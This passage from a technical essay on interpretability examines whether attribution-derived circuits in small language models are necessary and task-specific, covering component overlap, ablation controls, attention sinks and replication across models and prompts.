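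| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 | 0.07 | −0.6 / 2.9 | 0.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.2 / 1.7 | 1.1 / −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.08 | 2.7 / 0.4 | −1.0 / 3.5 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 5.4 / 6.9 |

The necessity figures are for zero ablation, which did a lot of harm in Li and Janson's comparison. Under mean ablation the averages are 0.59 and 0.14, so the findings do not depend on using zeros.

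Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowers performance on that task by 0.7 points more on average than ablating another task's circuit. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points is misleading because the gap is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. The measure can detect specificity, because circuits that the same procedure built from single neurons had average gaps of more than 25 points.

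Circuits for different tasks also share many components. Li and Subramani measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23. The choice of method therefore affects which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Under RelP, the overlap between tasks starts at about 0.38 and falls almost to zero if a component must appear for every prompt to be included, but the circuits also shrink rapidly as that rule tightens.

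### The shared core and the rest

If two circuits overlap heavily, ablating either one removes mostly the same components, so the resulting performance losses can hardly differ. A fairer test is to ablate only the components they don't share. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared core and task-only components, which belong to just one of the two circuits, and ablated each set separately.

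Ablating the shared core did the most damage. For five of the six tasks, ablating the task-only components harmed the task no more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. The paper suggests that these components are either noise from the attribution method or parts that contribute to the task but cannot support it alone. It describes the random set as drawn from the rest of the model. If that includes the shared core, the control is harsh, because some random draws would contain components that every task needs. In Shi and colleagues' tests, too, the result for one circuit depended on where the random sets were drawn from.

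Addition is the exception. Ablating its task-only components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. This also harmed addition more than the control did, so the drop isn't just because addition is easily disturbed.

The circuit for addition contains components that matter much more to addition than to other tasks. Ablating the whole circuit still gives almost no gap, because it also removes the shared core, which disrupts every task. A gap near zero therefore shows only that the circuit as a whole is a bad guide to where the ability lies, and some of its components may still be specific to the task. To find the more specific components, the paper suggests selecting those that score high for one task relative to others, instead of those that score high for that task alone.

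### How much of the overlap is forced

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 components. The top 10% under EAP-IG is 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Averaged over each task's prompts, it includes between 20.0 and 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task.

Two sets of 22 blocks, chosen from 26, cannot avoid each other. Together they have 44 members, and there are only 26 blocks to fill those places, so

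blocks in common ≥ 22 + 22 − 26 = 18

overlap ≥ 18 ÷ 26 = 0.69

Two sets of 22 MLP blocks chosen at random from 26 would share 22 × 22 ÷ 26 = 18.6 blocks on average, an overlap of about 0.73. The high overlap between pairs of tasks in Gemma, from 0.62 to 1.00, is therefore weak evidence about whether the tasks use the same mechanism. Some pairs fall below 0.69, the minimum for two sets of 22 blocks, because their circuits contain fewer than 22 blocks and also include a few heads. Reuse from prompt to prompt is also high in Gemma because circuits that each contain most of the MLP blocks must share many of them.

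The other models are different. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads, the average EAP-IG circuit contains about 20 blocks and 38 heads. Two random sets with the same numbers of blocks and heads would share about 16 components (14 blocks and 2 heads), but the actual circuits share about 30. For Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation, using the sizes of its actual circuits, predicts about 18 shared components by chance, and the observed number is 20. Li and Subramani's claim that tasks share components is therefore better supported in Llama than in Gemma.

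### Was a matched control possible?

A matched control must lie outside the circuit and contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit does, so one can exist only if the circuit holds at most half of the model's MLP blocks. The numbers below follow from the circuit sizes and compositions that Li and Subramani list for the usual thresholds.

| Model | MLP blocks in the model | MLP blocks in the six EAP-IG circuits | MLP blocks in the six RelP circuits |
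|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 19 to 24 | 4 to 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 26 | 21 to 24 | 6 to 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 16 to 28 | 11 to 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 28 | 17 to 28 | 13 to 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 28 to 35 | 16 to 28 |

All 30 EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks, so too few blocks remain outside each circuit to form the matched control that the paper describes. In both Llama models, the addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, leaving none for a control. The paper does not mention how it handled these cases. If the controls included attention heads to make up the shortfall, or were simply smaller, they probably did less damage than a properly matched set would have, which would make the average necessity of 0.56 too high by an unknown amount.

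This does not affect the specificity gap, which is calculated without the control. We also do not need a control to believe that a model missing most of its MLP blocks will do badly. But the study describes EAP-IG circuits as necessary and unspecific, which implies that the method picked out particularly important components. When a circuit includes nearly every MLP block, calling it "necessary" means little more than that the model needs its MLP blocks.

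A matched control was possible for 15 of the 30 RelP circuits, including all 12 in the Gemma models. Their necessity was low in every case, averaging 0.11, so ablating a RelP circuit did only slightly more harm than ablating a random set of components. RelP may often select components of little importance, which would be surprising because it closely matched actual patching in its own tests. Or the random sets may have been nearly as destructive as the circuits because they too contained several MLP blocks. Li and Subramani similarly found that ablating a handful of random components in OLMo-2-1B substantially reduced accuracy. Either way, most RelP circuits come close to failing the test of necessity, and if a circuit fails it, there is little reason to ask whether its effect is specific to the task.

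### When there is nothing left to lose

A floor effect can also hide specificity. If ablating a task's own circuit reduces accuracy on that task to zero, and ablating any other circuit does too, the gap is zero even if the task's own circuit is far more important.

The first version of the study suggests that this happened often. It used smaller circuits of components that recur in 97% of prompts, and it listed the losses by task. The table shows these losses for Llama-3.2-3B at two circuit sizes. In each cell, the first number is the loss from ablating the task's own circuit, and the second is the average loss from ablating the other five circuits.

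| Task | Circuits from the top 5% of components | Circuits from the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99 / 99 points | 99 / 99 points |
| ARC Challenge | 41 / 41 | 41 / 38 |
| ARC Easy | 56 / 57 | 57 / 57 |
| CopyColors | 66 / 70 | 74 / 70 |

On addition, the model lost 99 points whichever circuit was removed, so it could get at most 1% of the sums right. On the ARC tasks, the losses barely changed when the circuits grew much larger, which suggests that removing the smaller circuits had already done as much damage as the score could show. The revised study uses a looser rule that puts more components in each circuit, so the problem is unlikely to have gone away. Mean ablation doesn't solve it either, since replacing most MLP blocks with constants will also ruin the model.

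The revised results fit this explanation but do not prove it. When each prompt's circuit consists of only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit is specific in most models. At 5% and above, the gap mostly disappears. At the usual size, only the two Gemma models under RelP show a clear gap, and their circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks. In the other models, most RelP circuits contain more than half, and the gap is close to zero. This pattern covers only five models from three families, and something else about Gemma could explain it.

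Boolean logic has a different kind of floor effect. Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on it before any ablation, and the task has two possible answers, so the model was guessing. (An earlier version of the study reported that every model scored above 90% on every task.) Ablation therefore couldn't show that any circuit mattered for Boolean logic, and including such a task pulls the average gap towards zero.

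Huang's log-probabilities could show that ablating the addition circuit lowers the probability of the right sum much more than ablating the ARC circuit does, even if the model gets every sum wrong in both cases. But small differences between two badly damaged models are hard to interpret, so it would be more informative to ablate fewer components, so that accuracy falls only partway.

### Tasks that share a format

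Three of the six tasks, CopyColors and the easy and hard versions of the ARC exam, are multiple-choice, and their circuits are similar. The two ARC circuits overlap by 0.76 to 0.96, and under RelP the CopyColors circuit overlaps with them by 0.46 to 0.86.

This lowers the gap but cannot explain a value near zero. Suppose ARC Easy lost 60 points when Li and Subramani ablated any of the three multiple-choice circuits, and nothing when they ablated the other three. The average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits would be (60 + 60 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 24 points, leaving a gap of 36. For the gap to disappear, ablating the circuits for addition, Boolean logic and names must also damage ARC Easy about as much as ablating its own circuit does.

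The shared format matters more for interpreting what the ARC circuits do. The corrupted prompts keep the same question and options and change only the order of the options. A component that helps the model recall the relevant science may behave much the same on both versions, in which case either attribution method will give it a low score. Components that track which letter goes with the right option will score higher. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from these prompts that the result is the model's "science circuit", however specific the effect of ablating it.

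The model also answers all six tasks in a single token. None requires it to write a passage, use a tool or carry out a plan in several steps, abilities that an audit is more likely to examine. It is unclear whether longer tasks would have more or less distinct circuits. They use more of the model's general abilities, which would make their circuits harder to distinguish from others, but they might also use specialised components that a one-token answer never needs. The results also do not show what happens if a researcher ablates only attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks running, as Wang and colleagues did, because most of the circuit ablations here removed many MLP blocks and heads together.

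## Which components do many tasks share, and why?

Ablating the shared core of two circuits usually did more damage than ablating the rest, but interpreting this result requires knowing what the shared components do. Li and Subramani looked more closely at one model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found 17 components that appear in its EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads.

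Circuit size explains little of this overlap, unlike in Gemma 2 2B. The six circuits each contain between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Six random sets of the same sizes would have about three blocks in common, but the circuits share 14, close to the maximum of 16 set by the smallest circuit. Each circuit contains only 29 to 46 of the model's 672 heads, so six random selections would almost never share one.

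Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task to find out what the three heads do. For each prompt, they recorded which tokens each head attends to from the last token, where the model produces its answer.

| Head | Attention to the beginning-of-text marker | To the body of the prompt | To the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 (layer 4, head 10) | 76.2% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| L9H21 | 42.0% | 38.9% | 13.7% |
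| L15H18 | 14.4% | 73.7% | 2.0% |

L15H18 attends to the body of the prompt more than 99.9% of the model's heads do. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in the indirect object task. It seems to pick out the tokens the answer depends on. L9H21 divides its attention, and in the three multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer letters more than about 90% of heads do. L4H10 mostly attends to an "attention sink", a marker that carries no information about the task.

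Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary. Attention shows where a head reads from, but not what it adds to the residual stream. They did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks. The case study also does not ablate the 17 parts one at a time, so we don't know which of those parts the model needs most.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a side effect of how a transformer calculates attention. A head gives every token it can see a score, then converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

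weight on a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to repeated names must still attend to something when no name is repeated. Suppose three ordinary tokens each have a score of 0 and a beginning-of-text marker has a score of 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the marker gets 148 ÷ 151, or 98%, of the attention. If the head copies almost nothing from the marker, it adds almost nothing to the stream. Xiao and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

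If we delete the marker, each of the three ordinary tokens gets a third of the attention, and the head writes a mixture of irrelevant information into the stream. When many heads do this at once, we would expect performance to drop on every task. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the marker can substantially degrade models trained to rely on it.

Ablating a single idle head should do far less damage, because the head was adding very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, that the marker may matter to the whole model even if the model can work without some of the heads that attend to it. Being a sink therefore doesn't explain why L4H10 appears in all six circuits, and may even make its presence there more puzzling. The marker comes first in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so a head that attended only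 to the marker would have the same output on both and get an attribution score of zero. L4H10's score must come from its attention to other tokens, or from what it does at earlier positions.

A head can also have little effect on one task and be important on another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes one such head, 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. It has the largest effect of any head on the indirect object task, where it lowers the score of the wrong name. When the question is about the colour of an object, it attends mostly to the first token and usually gives the colour words less than 5% of its attention. An auditor who studied only the colour task might dismiss the head as an attention sink.

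Models don't have to contain sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks must be useful because they arise in training without anyone designing them, and predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. But *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) eliminated them by adding a gate that can directly reduce the output of attention. This worked in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Both results make sense if a head needs a way to do nothing and a sink is only one way to do that. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compared its own method of weakening sinks with gating while fine-tuning Qwen3 models, and its method scored better. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes, lose little performance when researchers mask their main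 sinks. The damage from removing a sink therefore shows what a particular trained model relies on, which the task itself may not require.

Sinks often occur at tokens with "massive activations", a few entries in the token's vector that are far larger than the others. However, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* found that a gate at a different point in the attention calculation eliminated the massive activations but left the sinks. Experiments therefore can't rely on suppressing the large entries to remove a sink.

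### Heads that look back

Some attention heads are useful for many tasks because their function does not depend on the text's topic. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head uses that information to continue a repeated phrase. If a text contains "grey heron" and later "grey" again, the induction head helps the model predict "heron" next.

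1. At "heron", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "grey".
2. At the second "grey", an induction head looks for a position with that record and finds "heron".
3. The induction head copies "heron" forward as a likely next word.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including the names in the indirect object task. Merullo and colleagues consider these heads and heads that detect duplicates to be the obvious cases of reuse.

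A head may also combine a general job with a narrower one. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Head 7.11 acts as a previous-token head throughout the prompt, but at the last token it attends more to recent members of the sequence than to earlier ones. Removing it from the circuit lowers performance by 42% to 45% on all three tasks. The ablation removes both functions at once, so it cannot show which one the tasks needed.

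### The first layer and the MLP blocks

Parts in the first layer work directly on the vectors for individual tokens, so ablating them can disturb everything that follows. Lan and colleagues found that removing head 0.1 reduced performance by 44% on numerals, 79% on number words and 52% on months. For the first two tasks, these were the largest drops among the heads they list. Yet head 0.1 has no role in their explanation of how the model continues a sequence, which starts with heads in layers 1 and 4. Three of the five heads Huang selected for copying were also in the first layer, and Huang could not establish that the five were specific to copying.

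Some MLP blocks are also needed for almost every task. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SCIURus* that setting an early or late MLP block to zero sometimes severely damages a model's ability to produce coherent language. Besides putting tokens into a usable form, these blocks may store knowledge or adjust information about position, as Li and Subramani suggest.

Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect, but Li and Subramani's results barely changed under mean ablation. Their models evidently depend on what the blocks compute for each prompt.

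A block that several tasks need can still have a specific function. In GPT-2 small, Lan and colleagues found that ablating the MLP block in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90% on all three sequence tasks. They also converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, and for most prompts the right answer first appeared after this block. The block therefore seems to work out the next member of the sequence, whether that is "5" or "May". In Llama-2-7B, they found that the tasks needed most of the 32 MLP blocks, which makes it harder to assign a specific function to any one of them.

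### Two readings of overlap

A large overlap between two circuits can mean that the tasks share an algorithm, such as finding a repeated word and using it to decide what to copy. It can also mean that both tasks depend on the same general machinery, just as two programs on one computer both need its power supply. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse interpreted overlap as a shared algorithm without ruling out shared general machinery. Two tasks might even use different features stored in the same component, and so share less than the overlap suggests.

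The two readings lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | If the tasks share an algorithm | If they share only general machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the shared parts and test unrelated tasks | Unrelated tasks suffer little | Unrelated tasks suffer too |
| Run one task's circuit alone on the other task | It does at least part of the task | It usually fails |
| Change what a shared part does in one task, as its role in the other suggests | The answer changes as predicted | There is no reason to expect the predicted change |

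The first experiment nearly measures the specificity gap. It can mislead if very many tasks use the shared algorithm. For example, ablating a head that copies words from the prompt might harm dozens of tasks. The third experiment is the most informative because it tests both what a part does and whether the model depends on it.

### How much related tasks share

The best-known evidence that tasks reuse components predates 2025 and comes from old, small models. Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect object task with Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects and their colours and then asks for the colour of one. They used path patching, which replaces one head's output but lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. They patched only attention heads, letting the MLP blocks recompute, and worked backwards from the answer to find which heads feed which others.

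Both circuits have heads that detect a repeated name or object and "mover" heads that copy a word to the output. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, whereas in the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass them information about which object the question is about. The two circuits contain 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) are in both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads, the three content gatherer heads and head 19.1. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of heads the same sizes as these circuits would share only about two.

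General-purpose heads would also recur more often than chance, so a comparison with chance does not separate the readings. An unrelated task is a better comparison. Merullo and colleagues point to a published circuit for completing a range of years with a later date. In GPT-2 small, it has essentially no overlap with the indirect object circuit, either in the heads or in what they do. This is some evidence that two circuits need not share heads. It is not evidence about MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared parts in Li and Subramani's case study.

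A more recent study compared ten closely related tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings, for instance by copying them, reversing them or swapping the first and last symbols. Their units are much finer than components: single entries in the output vectors of the attention and MLP stages. To find each circuit, they trained a mask that keeps some entries and replaces the rest with averages, minimising

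loss = mismatch with the full model's output + λ × number of entries kept

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of between 0.20 and 0.30. Reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, and two ways of joining strings by 0.46. The reversing and swapping circuits each keep 16% of the entries, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.09. Similar tasks do share more, then, but there is a better way to find out whether they share a function.

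### Running one circuit on another task

Mondorf and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, still replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from its original task. The table gives accuracy for some of the circuit-task pairs.

| Circuit | Task it was tested on | Overlap between the two tasks' circuits | Accuracy on the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | Copy | 0.27 | 90% |
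| Copy | Repeat the string | 0.27 | 0% |
| Swap first and last | Reverse | 0.42 | 27% |
| Reverse | Swap first and last | 0.42 | 1% |

The "repeat" circuit can copy a string even though it shares relatively little with the copying circuit. The reversing and swapping circuits share more with each other, but neither does the other's task well. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of shared function. It is also symmetrical, so it can't show when one circuit can do another's task but not the reverse. A circuit that writes a string twice can plausibly write it once, but the copying circuit lacks whatever makes the model start again.

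Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuits for repeating and reversing. Separately, these scored 6% and 0% on a third task, writing a string and then its last symbol again. A circuit that kept the parts of both scored 78%. They take this as a sign of some modularity, meaning that the model can recombine parts for new purposes. However, the combined circuit is larger than either original, so a fair control would add the same number of random entries to the "repeat" circuit. Combining the circuits also reduced accuracy on reversing from 96% to 10%.

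### Ablating the shared parts

Lan and colleagues ablated the heads they had found for continuing sequences in Llama-2-7B, then tested the model on other problems. The table gives the share of prompts the model got wrong after the ablation.

| Task | Numeral heads ablated | Number-word heads ablated | Month heads ablated | Random components ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up in twos | 96% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
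| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 32.8% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. Surprisingly, removing the heads used to continue sequences of months ruins addition, and the comparison with random sets shows that the damage is not due simply to the number of parts removed. But the random sets excluded the parts that all three sequence tasks share. If those parts include heads that every task needs, ablating them would harm addition for reasons unrelated to numbers. The test used mathematical prompts. Asking the model to complete a sentence about Mary and John would have been a useful check, because failure on that too would support the interpretation that the removed heads serve many kinds of task.

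Teplica and colleagues tested whether, in more modern models, the parts that produce an answer also determine the model's confidence in it. To measure confidence, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last layer and predicts whether its answer will be right. They then zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Layers that affected accuracy also tended to affect the probe. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, this relationship was stronger than expected from randomly shuffling the layers (p < 0.05).

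If a few layers were essential to all language processing, zeroing one of them would ruin the answer and disrupt the activations that the confidence probe reads, whether or not answering and judging confidence share a mechanism. Shuffling the layers doesn't rule this out, because it tests only whether the same layers affect both measures.

### Changing what a shared part does

Another experiment by Teplica and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection. They blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and then restored the model's original internal state at one place at a time. When this brought back the right answer, it usually brought back the probe's confidence too, and in most models one predicted the other well (R² above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect fit). A part that does the same thing for every question could not restore the missing subject, so such parts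 alone are unlikely to explain the result. But two separate mechanisms would also recover together if they read the subject from the same place. Teplica and colleagues also note that the heads that carry the answer to the last token are often in different layers from those that carry the confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a shared source of information than for a fully shared circuit.

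Merullo and colleagues tested this more directly. GPT-2 Medium gets 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. Its answer is always one of the three colours listed, but often the wrong one. Its inhibition heads are active on this task but spread their attention over all the colours, so they don't help the mover heads select the right one. If the inhibition heads work as they do in the indirect object task, directing their attention to the two wrong colours should steer the mover heads to the right one.

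Merullo and colleagues made the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 split their attention equally between the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

The accuracy figure alone overstates the case for a shared circuit. The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong, so they supplied much of the answer. Head 19.1 directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, a gain that requires no shared circuit. Changing only the inhibition heads provides better evidence. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and Merullo and colleagues found that the heads' direct effect on the answer was too small to explain this gain, so most of their effect must pass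 through later parts such as the mover heads. This is good evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm, though for only one pair of tasks in one 2019 model.

Researchers could test L15H18 in Llama-3.2-3B in a similar way, by forcing it to attend to a single name in the indirect object task or to one of the two numbers in an addition problem. If the answer shifted towards that name, and the sum changed as though that number counted for more, this would show that the head has a similar function in both tasks. If the answers got worse without shifting in any particular direction, the case for a shared algorithm would be weaker.

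### Reuse as a way to generalise

Li and Subramani also consider the view that circuits may overlap because training favours parts that work in many situations, not because the method is flawed. A model that can retrieve a word from any context can cope with contexts it has never seen. On this view, it is a mistake to expect a separate circuit for each task, and the shared core is worth studying in itself. Merullo and colleagues add that if a model handled every task differently, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

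The argument is convincing for induction heads and for the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, because researchers know what these heads do and can predict the effect of changing them. It is weaker for the 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, whose functions Li and Subramani left for later work. Some of these blocks may perform reusable steps, while others may mainly keep the residual stream in a form that later layers can use.

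A shared part is a poor target for an auditor who wants to remove one ability, even if reuse is how models generalise. Lan and colleagues warn that editing one circuit may affect another that shares its parts. When someone switches off a head to disable one task, the model loses more if that head also contributes heavily to many others.

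## Would another auditor find the same components?

If one auditor reports that a skill lies in five particular attention heads, a second auditor who uses a different search method, model or set of prompts may find different components. The search methods EAP-IG and RelP, for example, pick largely different components for the same task. Even choices that look trivial, such as which names appear in the prompts, affect the result.

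### Four tasks in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied one procedure to four tasks in three models and found that the most important heads often differed in kind from model to model. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its claims go further than its figures support.

Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers that learned from different collections of text. The third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token to only 8 of the 64 small networks that replace an MLP block, so it has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time. One task is the indirect object task. The others are:

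- greater-than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
- successor sequences, in which it continues a list of days, months, ordinals or numbers;
- variable binding, in which it reads "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and should answer "Paris".

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose an attention pattern that ought to serve the task. For greater-than, this is attention from the last token to the last two digits of the first year.
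2. Score every head by how strongly it follows the pattern, and take the top five. For two general patterns, previous-token and induction, take every head above a threshold.
3. Mean-ablate these heads as a group and measure the change in accuracy and in logit difference.
4. Ablate ten random groups with the same number of heads in the same layers, leaving out the chosen heads.

Unlike an attribution method, Xu's method picks heads only by where they attend, so ablating them is a real test of whether they matter. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating the chosen heads, followed by the average change from ablating a random group.

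| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object task, name movers | +7 / +2.7 | −17 / −9.6 | −18 / −0.5 |
| Indirect object task, inhibition heads | −33 / −4.4 | −32 / −6.6 | +1 / −10.6 |
| Greater-than heads | −69 / 0.0 | −1 / 0.0 | −5 / 0.0 |
| Successor heads | −38 / −21.0 | −81 / −57.5 | −2 / −21.3 |

Some of these results are very clear in one model but don't carry over to the others. Pythia loses 69 points on greater-than without its five chosen heads and none without random heads. OLMoE loses 18 points on the indirect object task without its name movers and 0.5 without random heads. But removing the greater-than heads barely affects OLMo's accuracy, and removing the name movers slightly improves Pythia's.

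On the indirect object task, each model depends most on a different kind of head: inhibition heads in OLMo, name movers in OLMoE and previous-token heads in Pythia. Removing the previous-token heads lowers accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raises it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. An auditor who applied one model's list of important head types to another would ablate the wrong heads.

Xu concludes more broadly that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a primary set of heads at a similar effect size. Variable binding may be an exception. Ablating the previous-token heads hurts accuracy most on that task in both models, lowering OLMo's by 32.0 points from 79.0% and OLMoE's by 37.6 points from 91.0%. Each model loses about two-fifths of its accuracy, so the effect sizes look similar.

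The choice of score can also change which heads look most important. In OLMoE, ablating the previous-token heads lowers accuracy on the greater-than task by 6.0 points and ablating the greater-than heads lowers it by 4.6, so Xu calls the previous-token heads primary. But the five greater-than heads have a slightly larger effect on the logit difference than the eight previous-token heads (2.33 against 2.21). In OLMo, ablating the greater-than heads lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points but lowers the logit difference by 1.98.

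The near tie in OLMoE also weakens Xu's hypothesis that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. The evidence comes from three tasks in one model, including greater-than. Xu presents the hypothesis as one to test on other mixture-of-experts models.

The results with ten random groups cover only the heads in the table, not the previous-token heads or any heads for variable binding. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, and concludes that the model is too small for the task. But Wang and colleagues report a far higher figure for the same model, so the cause is more likely to be Xu's prompts or scoring, which may have affected the results for the other models too.

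Components may be more similar across related models. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues found consistent circuits for the indirect object task across Pythia models of different sizes. Even so, a head is unlikely to be in the same position in each model. Xu cites an earlier experiment in the same series in which six copies of a small model, trained from different random starting points, developed their induction heads in different places.

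### When the control does the damage

Removing the five successor heads in OLMo causes the largest drop in accuracy in the table, and the model then gets no sequences right. But all five are in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowers accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Removing the successor heads lowers it 1.4 times as much, which is weak evidence that they are specific to sequences.

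The effect of such a destructive control also varies widely between draws. Xu at first compared Pythia's successor heads with one random group. Ablating that group lowered the score by 3.4 points, so the 38-point loss from ablating the successor heads looked eleven times as large. Over ten random groups, the average loss was 21.0 points, and single groups ranged from a loss of 73 to a gain of 1. Two auditors who each drew one control could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same heads.

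Xu attributes the problem to the first layer, where heads do essential processing of the input. That explanation fits OLMo, but Pythia's five successor heads are all in later layers (1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, counting from zero). Pythia's previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, and removing them lowers the score on this task by 28 points, so some random groups may have included some of them. Matching the layer therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless control, and an auditor needs to see how the results vary across many random draws.

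### Five outcomes

A study that reports only whether it found a circuit would hide most of these differences. Xu sorts the results into five outcomes instead.

| Outcome | What the ablation shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest loss of any group tested, at least three times the control's | Greater-than heads in Pythia, −69 |
| Secondary cause | A loss of usually 10 points or more, at least three times the control's, but another group matters more | Inhibition heads in Pythia, −33 |
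| Correlate | Little or no loss, although the heads attend as expected, because earlier layers have already worked out the answer | Name movers in Pythia, +7 |
| Interferer | Accuracy rises, even when the heads are removed singly | Variable-binding heads in Pythia, +37 |
| Null | An effect within about one standard deviation of the control's | Successor heads in OLMoE, −2 |

Xu applies the thresholds loosely. In OLMo, the name movers count as a secondary cause at 1.8 times the control, while the successor heads remain primary at 1.4 times. The categories are still useful, because a head can attend to the right word and have any of the five effects.

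The interferers are the most surprising case. Pythia gets 49% of the variable-binding prompts right. When Xu removed the five heads that attended most strongly to the right city, accuracy rose to 86.4%. Removing any one of them alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Some of the gain could come from the model naming any city more often, since it had often answered with a word that wasn't a city. But the logit difference between the right city and the wrong one also rose, from 0.39 to about 1.4, so the model also got better at choosing between them.

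Four of the five heads mainly attend to the first token, as attention sinks do. Xu suggests that what they add to the residual stream competes with the useful signal. When the search excluded such heads, it found five others whose removal lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same exclusion made the search worse in OLMo. All five heads originally chosen there mainly attend to the first token, but three of them support the task, and removing their replacements lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Xu recommends ablating each chosen head individually as well as ablating the group, and notes that the study found only one clear case of interference.

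### The same model with different prompts

Changing the prompts is a milder test than changing the model, and Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a way to measure how much it matters. Instead of choosing a set of parts, Sun keeps a score for every edge, namely how much worse the model does, on average, when that edge is ablated. This gives a ranking of edges for each type of prompt. Then

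stability = average rank correlation between the scores for two types of prompt

where the types are weighted by how common they are. If there are several ways to divide a task into types, the lowest average counts.

Sun divided addition into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and scored over 79,000 edges of Gemma 2 2B for each type. When the correlation threshold for linking two types was 0.6, the types formed roughly five families, such as sums whose first number is longer and sums whose second number is longer. When the threshold was 0.4, they formed a single family. Whether Gemma has one addition circuit or five therefore depends on the threshold.

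The families are somewhat related to what the model can do. Gemma got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% when the order was reversed. Sun takes this as a sign that the model doesn't treat the two orders as the same problem. An auditor who searched for "the addition circuit" using only one kind of sum might miss edges that matter for other kinds.

More stability is not always better, however. Sun added brackets to expressions given to phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In expressions made of "not", "true" and "false", brackets make no difference to the answer, yet the scores changed and accuracy fell by 40%. The scores also changed for expressions containing "and", but that change is appropriate because brackets can alter the answer.

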